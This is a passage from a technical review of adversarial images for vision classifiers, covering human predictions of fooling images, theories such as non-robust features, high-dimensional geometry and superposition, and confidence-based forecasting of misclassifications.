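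|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, random wrong label | 2 | 50% | 74.2% | 48.4% | 98% |
| Patterns, AlexNet's second choice | 2 | 50% | 61.6% | 23.2% | 91% |
| Patterns, all labels | 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 8.2% | 88% |
| Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 90% |
| Static | 8 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 18.8% | 81% |
| Digits | 9 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 5.5% | 89% |
| Noise in a corner | 2 | 50% | 73.5% | 47.0% | 87% |
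| 3D objects | 2 | 50% | 59.6% | 19.1% | 83% |

The adjusted figure falls from 48.4% with two options to 8.2% with 48 on the same images. It would stay about the same if people recognised what AlexNet had identified in a pattern, so they mostly use the picture to rule out unlikely labels. None of the 335 participants who chose from 48 labels matched AlexNet on half or more of the images.

A few images account for much of the agreement between people and AlexNet. One that AlexNet labelled "chain-link fence" looks like a chain-link fence. Agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance.

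A crowd guesses AlexNet's labels somewhat better than a single person does. The most popular answer matched AlexNet's label for 12 of the 48 images (25%), while the average participant matched it for 10%.

### Harder options and other images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 people. In the first, they asked participants to choose among four labels for each of ten of the 48 patterns. One group saw AlexNet's label with three random labels from the set and agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time. The other group saw AlexNet's label with three alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

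AlexNet had chosen "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, although all of these labels were available to it. Zhou and Firestone meant their test with the second choice to rule out superficial guessing, but when a network is that confident in one label, people may not find its second choice tempting.

The size of this drop depends on who picks the wrong options, and here the researchers picked them by eye. An experimenter could push agreement below chance by listing labels that fit the image better than the network's label does. The result still matters for prediction, because a tester who has only the image can't know which plausible labels to rule out.

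The second experiment compared different images with the same label. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class, and 100 people picked the ones most and least like the class. New participants then labelled these images, choosing from four random labels. Their agreement with the network was well above chance (25%) for the most typical images and significantly below chance for the least typical ones, though the network was equally confident in both. So people may be able to guess the network's label for one "penguin" image but not for another.

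People were also much worse at guessing the labels that a network trained on MNIST gave to images evolved to fool it. With ten options, they agreed with the network on about 26% of the ImageNet images. For the MNIST images, agreement was close to the 10% expected by chance, and exactly at chance when the images looked like TV static.

Static that fools ImageNet networks can be just as hard for people to interpret. In their fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the gradients of AlexNet or ResNet-18 until the network was more than 99% confident in a chosen class. Participants picking the right image out of three performed at chance overall, and they did not do significantly better than chance on any single image. The evolved static in the earlier study may have been easier because, as Zhou and Firestone noted, those images often contain a small "object"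 near the centre.

Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class if the noise is visible, the image also fools other models, and the model recognises ordinary objects as well as people do. In the last of the five experiments, Dujmović and colleagues started with 10,000 evolved images and chose 20 to which at least nine of ten networks confidently gave the same label. People again did much better than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly worse than chance when the alternatives were tempting. With the tempting labels, a randomly chosen person agreed with a randomly chosen network only about 10% of the time. Agreement was low partly because the researchers based those labels on what 20 other people had said the images looked like. But the networks could choose them too, and two networks still agreed with each other more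 than 90% of the time. An image that fools many networks in the same way therefore doesn't necessarily look like the target class to people.

### What the two sides still dispute

Firestone peer-reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published the review. Firestone argued that the original study was meant only to refute the description "totally unrecognizable", and compared it to testing a diet described as totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose weight, that claim is false, even if each loses only a little. According to the review, Nguyen had since agreed that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

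Zhou and Firestone are right on that narrow question, since every average in the table is above chance. But an average of 10% with 48 options doesn't support the much stronger claim of a "reliable guide".

People may also perceive more than they can report. Lepori and Firestone (2020) make this argument about speech designed to fool machines in *Can you hear me now?*, and conclude that direct questions can underestimate how much human and machine perception overlap. This matters for theories of vision but doesn't help a tester, who can use only what people are able to report.

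### Whether altered photographs sway people

Most of the images in these experiments contained visible patterns. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered photograph of a panda. Changes of this kind are often too small for a screen to display. People might still respond slightly to such changes without noticing them.

Elsayed and colleagues found such an effect with briefly shown photographs. Since any noise can make a photograph harder to recognise, they also tested the same changes turned upside down. Two networks that had played no part in making the images fell for the original changes between 57% and 89% of the time, but the upside-down version altered their answers in fewer than 1.5% of cases. People did worse with the original changes too, though not all of them:

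| Choice | People less accurate with the original changes than with flipped ones |
|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 22 of 35 |
| Spider or snake | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 23 of 32 |

In another test, neither option was right. Participants might see an aeroplane, altered towards "dog", and have to answer "cat" or "dog". For all three pairs, they chose the attack's target class more than half of the time, so the changes did more than blur the picture.

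*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently from the same experiment, since the numbers of participants are identical. With unlimited time, people still confused cats and dogs slightly more often, 13.5% of the time compared with 8.9% when the changes were flipped. However, changes of up to 32 steps out of 255 can hide part of an animal, and the researchers accept that this may explain some of the effect.

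Further experiments therefore used changes of 2 to 16 steps and no time limit. In one of them, nearly 400 participants saw two copies of the same photograph, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the more cat-like copy. The photograph could show something unrelated, such as an omelette, but people still picked the copy altered towards "cat" 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At 2 steps they did so 52% of the time. A network that hadn't been used to make the images picked that copy 85.3% of the time.

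An effect of this size is real but almost useless for predicting how a network will respond to a single image. Across the three experiments of this kind, the correlation between an image pair's influence on people and its influence on a separate network ranged from 0.13 to 0.29.

The effect is much larger if the attacker uses a different kind of network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs using the gradients of ResNet-50 networks. Some of these networks were ordinary and others were trained to resist attack. People saw each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. The L2 budget was 30, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread over the 150,528 values in an image, that is a typical change of about 20 steps out of 255.

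Image changes generated using an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. When the changes were generated using a network that resists such attacks, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

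The attack also worked when it started from random noise. People chose the intended category 70% of the time, although some categories never looked convincing. In the experiment with AlexNet and ResNet-18, people did no better than chance on images that also began as random pixels. How well people can guess a label therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained. A model trained to resist small changes has to rely more on features that people can see, so its mistakes under attack are easier to guess. Some of these labels may not be mistakes, because if most people see a dog in the altered photograph, "dog" is arguably the right answer.

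### Predicting errors on ordinary photographs

A tester more often needs to know which unaltered photographs a model will get wrong. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) reports five experiments on whether people can predict this, using natural photographs that consistently fool many models. For example, a network might label a straw beach umbrella "broom" or a bird with its shadow "sundial". People could predict which photographs the models would misclassify, and how. They could do so even when the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream rather than in a choice between two options.

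Of these studies, this one comes closest to forecasting a model's failures. But photographs that fool almost every model are extreme cases, and flags that are mostly correct in a balanced test can be mostly wrong when errors are rare. Suppose a person flags 75% of the photographs a model gets wrong and 25% of those it gets right. If the model gets half of the photographs wrong, 75% of the flags are correct. If it gets 50 out of 1,000 wrong, the person flags about 38 of those and about 238 that the model gets right, so only about 14% of the flags are correct.

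In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict whether a model would correctly answer questions about pictures, such as "What room is this?" Always predicting "correct" was right 58.3% of the time. People without any experience of the model were right 62.7% of the time. People who had first made 50 predictions and learned the result of each scored about 13 points higher.

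Experience helped even more when people had to guess the model's exact answer, raising their accuracy from 21.3% to 51.1%. Before the feedback, they did worse than the 31.4% they would have scored by always naming the model's most common answer to the question. They partly learned the habits of this particular model, for instance that it nearly always answered "no" to "Is it raining?" and gave "daytime" instead of a clock time. Each participant saw only one question, with 100 pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how far such knowledge applies to other questions.

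Showing people the model's confidence, or a map of the image regions that influenced its answer, made no significant difference. However, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, found that example images and maps of influential regions each helped people catch errors on photographs that fool classifiers, though the benefits were not additive. Folke and colleagues attribute people's difficulty to an assumption that the model decides as they would.

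### Current models

Later research suggests that people still make this assumption about newer systems and that it is often wrong. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of problems that did not involve images. Their average predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

People who predict a vision model's mistakes from what they find difficult themselves can get the order of difficulty backwards. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes vision-language models that recognise real objects but struggle with apparently simpler tasks, such as identifying geometric shapes or separating two overlapping ones. The researcher Katherine Storrs calls this an "incredibly rare pattern of deficits in a human". She attributes it to training data that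 contain the names of plenty of objects but few descriptions of the exact position and shape of lines.

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that image models that were more accurate than people overall still made consistently different mistakes from them. This difference makes a model's mistakes hard for people to predict, but it also makes people useful for checking the model. A simple method of combining human and model answers did better than people alone, the models alone or several models together.

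### From a short list to an unaided prediction

Zhou and Firestone's participants had a lot of help. They saw an image that someone else had found, knew that a network had given it a surprising label, and chose from a list that included that label. Lengthening the list from two labels to 48 cut agreement from 74% to 10%, and even the longer list left out 952 of AlexNet's 1,000 classes. Someone who has to name a fooling image unaided has neither the image nor a list of labels, and must also be right that the model will fail.

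The researchers who predicted that vision-language models would miscount the legs of altered animals come closest to predicting a model's mistakes. They based this prediction on what the models had learned and how earlier ones had failed, rather than on imagining how a picture would look to a machine. The feedback experiment is consistent with this, since people improved by learning how one model tended to respond.

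Human guesses are most useful to testers for deciding which photographs to try first. The people guessing should see the model's answers to some practice images beforehand.

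## What the theories of adversarial images predict

People can't guess a model's mistake when the change that causes it is too small to see, but a theory of why models fail might do better. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early linear argument that tiny changes add up over many pixels. Later theories are based on patterns in the training data, the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, the size of the region that a model assigns to each class, and the way a network stores features.

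A theory could predict up to five things before anyone runs an attack: that some change to an image will fool the model, which way to change the pixels, whether the changed image will also fool other models, which classes are most vulnerable, and which kinds of scene will fool the model.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't favor visible features such as ears and tails over these patterns. An attacker can then reverse the patterns with a tiny change to the image.

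They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y·f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3 for one feature and 0.8 for another, and an attacker can shift either feature by 0.5. The first average falls to −0.2, so that feature now points to the wrong class, which makes it useful but non-robust. The second falls to 0.3, so that feature is still useful.

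To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a different class, such as "cat".
3. Alter the photograph slightly so that the network labels it "cat".
4. Save it with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
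5. Repeat this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the results.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the wrong class at random. In the other, it depended on the right class, so that every dog might become a "cat". The visible features in this second version are worse than useless, because a network that relied on them would label the dogs in the test set "cat". The new networks nevertheless did far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10:

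| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the small changes had carried real information about the classes.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack also adds faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 photographs using only ten features that provably withstand small changes. It scored 23.5% with the random labels but only 6.81% with the fixed ones. Robust features therefore explain part of the result with random labels, but Goh found no sign that they explain the result with fixed labels.

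Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled photographs even if they haven't been altered. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, had it label the 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace argued that the wrong labels pass on what the first network has learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this supports their view, since the new network could do well on ordinary photographs only by learning features that are useful for classifying them.

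The most important objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who made adversarial images that teach a new network almost nothing. At each step, his attack raises one network's confidence in the wrong label while keeping ten other networks confident in the right one. The table compares it with PGD on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255:

| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
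|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gets the same wrong label from a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy after training on the altered images | 23.7% | 2.5% |

A network can therefore have weaknesses that have nothing to do with useful features. Nakkiran also created such a weakness by training a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images that were either all black or all white, with slight noise. A simple classifier could withstand changes to these images of almost half the range from black to white. But 10% of the training images had the wrong label, and after the ResNet-18 had memorised nearly all the labels, a change of 0.5% of that range altered its answer on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped the training after one pass through the images, the network was robust.

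Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial images come from useful features, or that the data alone cause them. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images, from which a new network learned almost nothing, hardly transferred either. The original study had found the same link between learning and transfer when it trained five network designs on the altered photographs with fixed labels. The better a design then did on the ordinary test set, the more often adversarial images made for the first network fooled normally trained networks of that design.

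Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the hidden features are. They made versions of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on each in four ways, three of which need no labels (for example, learning to fill in missing parts of a picture). They compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on robust features reached at least 79.1% of that accuracy, but those trained on non-robust features reached as little as 30.7%. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one type of training. They also found that adversarial images hardly transfer between networks trained in different ways.

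The theory predicts that a network trained only for accuracy will be vulnerable, and that attacks will transfer best between networks that learn the same features. It doesn't predict the direction in which an image must be changed to fool the network, because finding the features requires a trained network and its gradients.

### High-dimensional geometry

Some theorems aim to show that adversarial images must exist whatever the model has learned. The best known is by Shafahi and colleagues, from 2018. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate it with a small correction. It makes three assumptions:

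- Every colour value lies between 0 and 1, so an image with n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube.
- The images of a class follow a probability density that is nowhere greater than U.
- The classifier assigns less than half of the cube's volume to that class.

Take a random image of the class. With a probability of at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either mislabels the image already or changes its answer after some change with an L2 size of at most ε. The theorem covers every classifier, even one that makes no mistakes on unaltered images. It relies on a fact about cubes with many dimensions: if a region fills at least half of the cube, almost all the remaining volume lies very close to it.

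If the images of a class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and for ε = 1 the probability would be at least 99.3%. In a 224-by-224 photograph, an L2 change of 1 is a typical change of about two thirds of a colour step per value, so nearly every photograph could be altered invisibly to fool any model.

Almost every point in the cube looks like static, so real photographs are not spread evenly across it. If the images of a class occupy only a fraction V of the cube, U is at least 1/V. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated V for pictures of vegetable seeds, food and computer-generated scenes by fitting a box around the images of each class, and reported it as λ, where V = exp(−λn). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96.

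With these values, the formula gives a positive probability only if ε²/n is greater than about λ/π. This means a typical change of 96% of the full colour range at 96 by 96 pixels, and about 50% at 32 by 32. The theorem is still true, but it guarantees nothing about small changes to images of these sizes.

The estimates of V are rough. The researchers needed more images than a class contained, so they made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise varying the originals. But V would have to be enormously larger for the theorem to imply anything about small changes. A class that occupies so little of the cube could in principle have a robust classifier, though only if the classes are also far enough apart.

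To see what happens in practice, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues resized the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, each for one size. For every network, they found the mean squared change per colour value that PGD needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Even for the most robust network at each size, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for the food and more than 20 for the generated scenes as the size rose from 64 to 400 pixels.

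Larger pictures are easier to fool a network with in the sense that each value has to change less. The largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total L2 change can grow even when the change per value shrinks. It grew from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the most robust networks on food, but fell from about 0.29 to 0.16 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the generated scenes. A tester can expect larger pictures to need a less visible change, but can't calculate how much less from the number of pixels alone.

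The researchers also proved that, for targeted attacks under similar assumptions, the extra change needed to get a chosen wrong label becomes negligible as the number of pixels grows. This proof also assumes a bounded density, so it has the same weakness for real photographs. In the experiments, the extra change shrank at higher resolutions, but some target labels remained much harder to reach than others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from geometry and data or from network design.

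*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* makes no assumptions about how photographs are distributed, but it makes strong ones about the network. The theorem covers untrained convolutional networks with random weights. The number of layers must stay fixed as the images get larger, and the layers can't widen too quickly. The activation function, which each layer applies to its outputs, must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, the common function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The network must also give a yes-or-no answer, decided by the sign of a single output.

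For any given image that meets the paper's limit on pixel values, a single gradient step then reverses the answer with a probability of at least 0.95 over the random weights. The length of the step doesn't grow with the number of pixels, so the change to each pixel gets smaller as images get larger.

The proof is easiest to follow for an attacker who moves continuously along the gradient. With high probability, three things are true:

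- The output is at most some number a in size.
- The gradient at the image has a length of at least C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C.

Along the whole path, the gradient therefore has a length of at least 2C/3. Moving a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so the sign flips. If a = 1 and C = 0.5, for example, moving a distance of 4 changes the output by at least 1.33.

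The word "most" in the title refers to random choices of weights, not to the networks people use. A random network has learned nothing, so its answer wasn't right before it changed. The result suggests that training isn't needed to create the weakness. But the guarantee is the same for every image that meets the conditions, whatever the image shows, so the theorem doesn't help predict which subjects are risky.

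### Perceptual manifolds

An image is easy to alter if the region that a model assigns to a wrong class comes close to it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied these regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images to which it gives that class with high confidence:

{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

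To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise, with colour values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They follow the gradient to raise the confidence in c, clipping values to that range, and stop when the confidence passes 0.9. They repeat this from new noise to collect more samples.

They then measure in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their main directions, the ratio is

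(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is along one direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. On ImageNet, the ratio was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for the manifolds of an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for photographs.

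CLIP gave similar results. The researchers counted an image as belonging to a text if the cosine between their vectors was at least 0.6. Real photographs typically reach only about 0.3 for a simple description. The ratio was above 135,000 for texts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for the meaningless text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The samples for both looked like noise. So the size of the region doesn't depend on whether the text describes anything, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation of fooling images.

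The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples are spread, which is different from dimension in the strict sense. A network's confidence changes continuously with the image, so if one image has a confidence above 0.9, all images close enough to it do too. Any perceptual manifold that contains such an image therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, even for a robust network. The starting noise is already spread evenly in all 3,072 directions, so a ratio of 3,060 partly reflects how little the noise had to change before the network's confidence rose above 0.9.

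To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues used a simplified model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, two random points differ by 1/6 on average, after squaring. For D = 3,072, it gives:

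| Dimensions of the ellipsoid | First term |
|---|---|
| d = 20 | 3,052/6 ≈ 509 |
| d = 3,060 | 12/6 = 2 |

The second term accounts for the ellipsoid's limited size, and it makes the total for a full-dimensional ellipsoid about 50 in the researchers' example, rather than close to 0. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a squared distance of only about 3. The simplified model therefore explains why more dimensions bring a manifold closer, but not why changes as small as 8/255 are enough.

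The researchers tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under strong attack. The more robust networks had manifolds with lower ratios, down to about 250, and random noise had to change more to reach them. Samples from the most robust networks were occasionally recognisable. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the recognisable samples were of horses, dogs and deer, whose ratios were only 80 to 140.

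Salvatore and colleagues conclude that models can't become fully robust until their manifolds have about as few dimensions as people's, but the correlation doesn't prove this. Training a network to resist attacks could lower the ratio and raise robust accuracy without either causing the other, and nobody reduced the ratio directly to see whether robustness followed. The two measurements are also related from the start, since noise that needs very little change will still look like noise and have a high ratio. One network reached a robust accuracy of 43.21% with ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a model can gain considerable resistance while its manifolds stay very large.

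The theory predicts that a network with larger manifolds will be easier to fool. The ratio also varies between the classes of one network, so it may indicate which wrong labels are easiest to reach. But measuring it takes white-box access and many gradient searches, so a tester who wants to know how robust a model is could attack the model directly instead.

### Superposition

The last theory concerns how a network stores what it has recognised. Each layer holds a list of numbers, and researchers often assume that a feature, such as "has fur" or "is round", corresponds to one direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. This works well on ordinary images because only a few features are active at once.

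Stevinson and colleagues write the value that a network reads for feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ·(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the feature's true strength, the sum runs over all other features, and vⱼ·vᵢ is the overlap between two directions. If an attacker activates 100 other features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with feature j by 0.05, the network reads an extra 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 for a feature that isn't there.

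Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial images. It would explain why the changes to these images look like noise, since they activate many unrelated features that share directions with the target. It would also explain the result of the experiment with mislabelled photographs, because the changes would be combinations of features that are useful on real images.

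They tested the idea on small networks that had to squeeze 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Making the features active less often led the networks to store more of them, and this generally made the networks more vulnerable, although vulnerability dropped when features were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition, so in these small networks superposition and vulnerability affect each other.

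Gorton and Lewis also studied a real network, ResNet-18, but could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody has a way to change superposition directly. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each layer's activations from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust versions of ResNet-18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. Another possible explanation, which Gorton and Lewis did not think of, is that a robust network ignores fine detail and so leaves the autoencoder less to reconstruct, whether or not the network's features overlap.

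### Calculating an attack from overlapping features

Stevinson and colleagues used superposition to predict the attack itself. Their artificial task gives a network evidence for several classes and asks which class has the most. The network first multiplies the input by a matrix Wₑ, which compresses it into fewer numbers than there are classes, and then computes a score for each class k by comparing the result with a vector wₖ. To raise the score of class k as much as possible relative to class j within an L2 budget, the attacker should use the change

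δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

For each piece of evidence, this means a change in proportion to vᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ), where vᵢ is the direction that represents class i. Suppose that a network stores five classes in two numbers, with their directions evenly spaced around a circle and vᵢ = wᵢ. To turn class 1 into class 2, the best changes are in these proportions:

| Evidence for class | Overlapping directions | Directions at right angles |
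|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | −0.69 | −1 |
| 2 (target) | +0.69 | +1 |
| 3 | +1.12 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.12 | 0 |

When the directions overlap, the attack changes classes 3 and 5 the most, although neither is the original or the target class. Avoiding overlap would take five numbers. The attacker could then only remove evidence for class 1 and add evidence for class 2, and doing enough of that turns the input into a real example of class 2.

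PGD found almost the same changes as the formula. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 when the network represented six classes with two numbers, 0.96 for 30 classes with ten numbers, and 0.92 for 90 classes with 30 numbers. Random directions had a similarity of 0. When the network had as many numbers as classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial input.

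The theory also predicts transfer. If one network's directions are a rotated or mirrored copy of another's, the overlaps are the same, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how closely related the evidence for different classes was in the training data, then trained pairs of networks from different random starting points:

| Training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
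| Evidence for each class independent | 5% |
| Classes related in pairs | 33% |
| All classes related in a ring | 98% |

With independent evidence, each network could arrange the classes differently, but with the ring, all of them had to learn nearly the same arrangement. Data can therefore cause transfer by determining which features overlap.

The researchers tested a weaker prediction on photographs. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output and used only the final weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the other classes. For example, one attack that made a network label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each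 class.

The prediction was best for the least realistic network, a transformer with a narrow layer of two numbers. It got only 58.7% of ordinary test images right, compared with 89.3% for the version with ten. Attacks also succeeded against the ten-number version, but overlap between the classes in its narrow layer explained little of their effect. In a transformer without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 at the weakest setting of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. It rose to 0.79 at strong settings, which made the network use fewer dimensions.

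Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Nakkiran's black and white images suggest another cause, because a network that only had to tell two classes apart became vulnerable by memorising wrong labels.

The theory also gives some information about classes. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tend to have similar directions, and networks trained from different starting points arrange the classes in much the same way. When the researchers forced one class's direction in the artificial task to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes didn't change the evidence for that class. A tester with the final weights could use the overlaps between directions to choose which pairs of classes to attack first, but the experiments on photographs didn't rank classes by how easily they could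 be attacked.

### From altered pixels to kinds of scene

The theories differ most in what they can predict about direction and transfer:

| Theory | Existence | Direction | Transfer | Vulnerable classes | Kinds of scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Yes, for models trained only for accuracy | No | Yes, between models that learn the same features | No | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues' theorem | Only for classes spread widely through the cube | No | No | Those with the lowest U, but the bound is empty for real photographs | No |
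| Theorem on convolutional networks | Yes, for random weights | The gradient | No | No | No |
| Perceptual manifolds | More likely with a higher participation ratio | No | No | Possibly, as target labels | No |
| Superposition | Yes, when features overlap enough | Yes in artificial tasks, partly for image classifiers | Yes in artificial tasks | Partly, from overlapping directions | No |

None of these theories predicts the cases in the last column. The theorems treat a photograph as a point in a cube, so an overturned bus differs from an upright one only in its pixel values. Perceptual manifolds include every photograph that a model confidently mislabels, but sampling from them starting with noise almost always produces more noise.

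The theory of non-robust features comes closer to predicting which images fool a model, because the same reasoning applies to visible patterns, such as the grass under cows. But a tester can predict that a model will have trouble with cows on a beach only by looking at the training photographs and describing the pattern in words. The features that Ilyas and colleagues isolated look like noise, so a tester can't translate them into a description of a scene.

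An experiment based on superposition could fill the last column. If researchers could identify the features in a trained network and measure how much they overlap, they could look for a set of ordinary features that together imitate another object. They could then describe a scene that contains all of them and test the model on new photographs of it. The main obstacle is finding the features. Stevinson and colleagues worked with the final layer because its directions correspond to known classes. They note that earlier layers, where features such as fur or wheels would be, first require tools like sparse autoencoders.

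## Forecasting whether a particular image will be misclassified

A company that uses a model to label photographs needs to know which answers to trust, though it can often manage without a theory of why models fail. It has no correct labels to compare the answers with. A failure forecast gives each image a risk score, so that people can check the riskiest answers first.

### The model's own confidence

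The simplest risk score is 1 minus the model's confidence in its top label. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that this score ranks answers well by their risk of being wrong, even though the confidences can be misleading. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 5% of the test images, with an average confidence of 80% in those wrong answers, but its confidence was usually higher when it was correct.

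They measured the ranking with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose a model makes two errors, with confidences of 0.60 and 0.90, and gives three correct answers, with confidences of 0.70, 0.95 and 0.98. The error has the lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct answer, all except 0.90 against 0.70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

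Confidence reached an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

It works much less well on photographs that tend to produce confident errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested it on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. The AUROC was 0.68 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 0.55 for a ResNet-50, which is little better than guessing.

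Shin and Kim attribute this to the information that the confidence leaves out. ViT-B/16 represents the image as a list of 768 numbers just before it calculates the class scores. When this list changes very slightly, the top confidence depends only on the part of the change along one direction, and changes in the 767 directions at right angles to it have almost no effect. An ordinary photograph of a dog and a very odd one can therefore get the same confidence.

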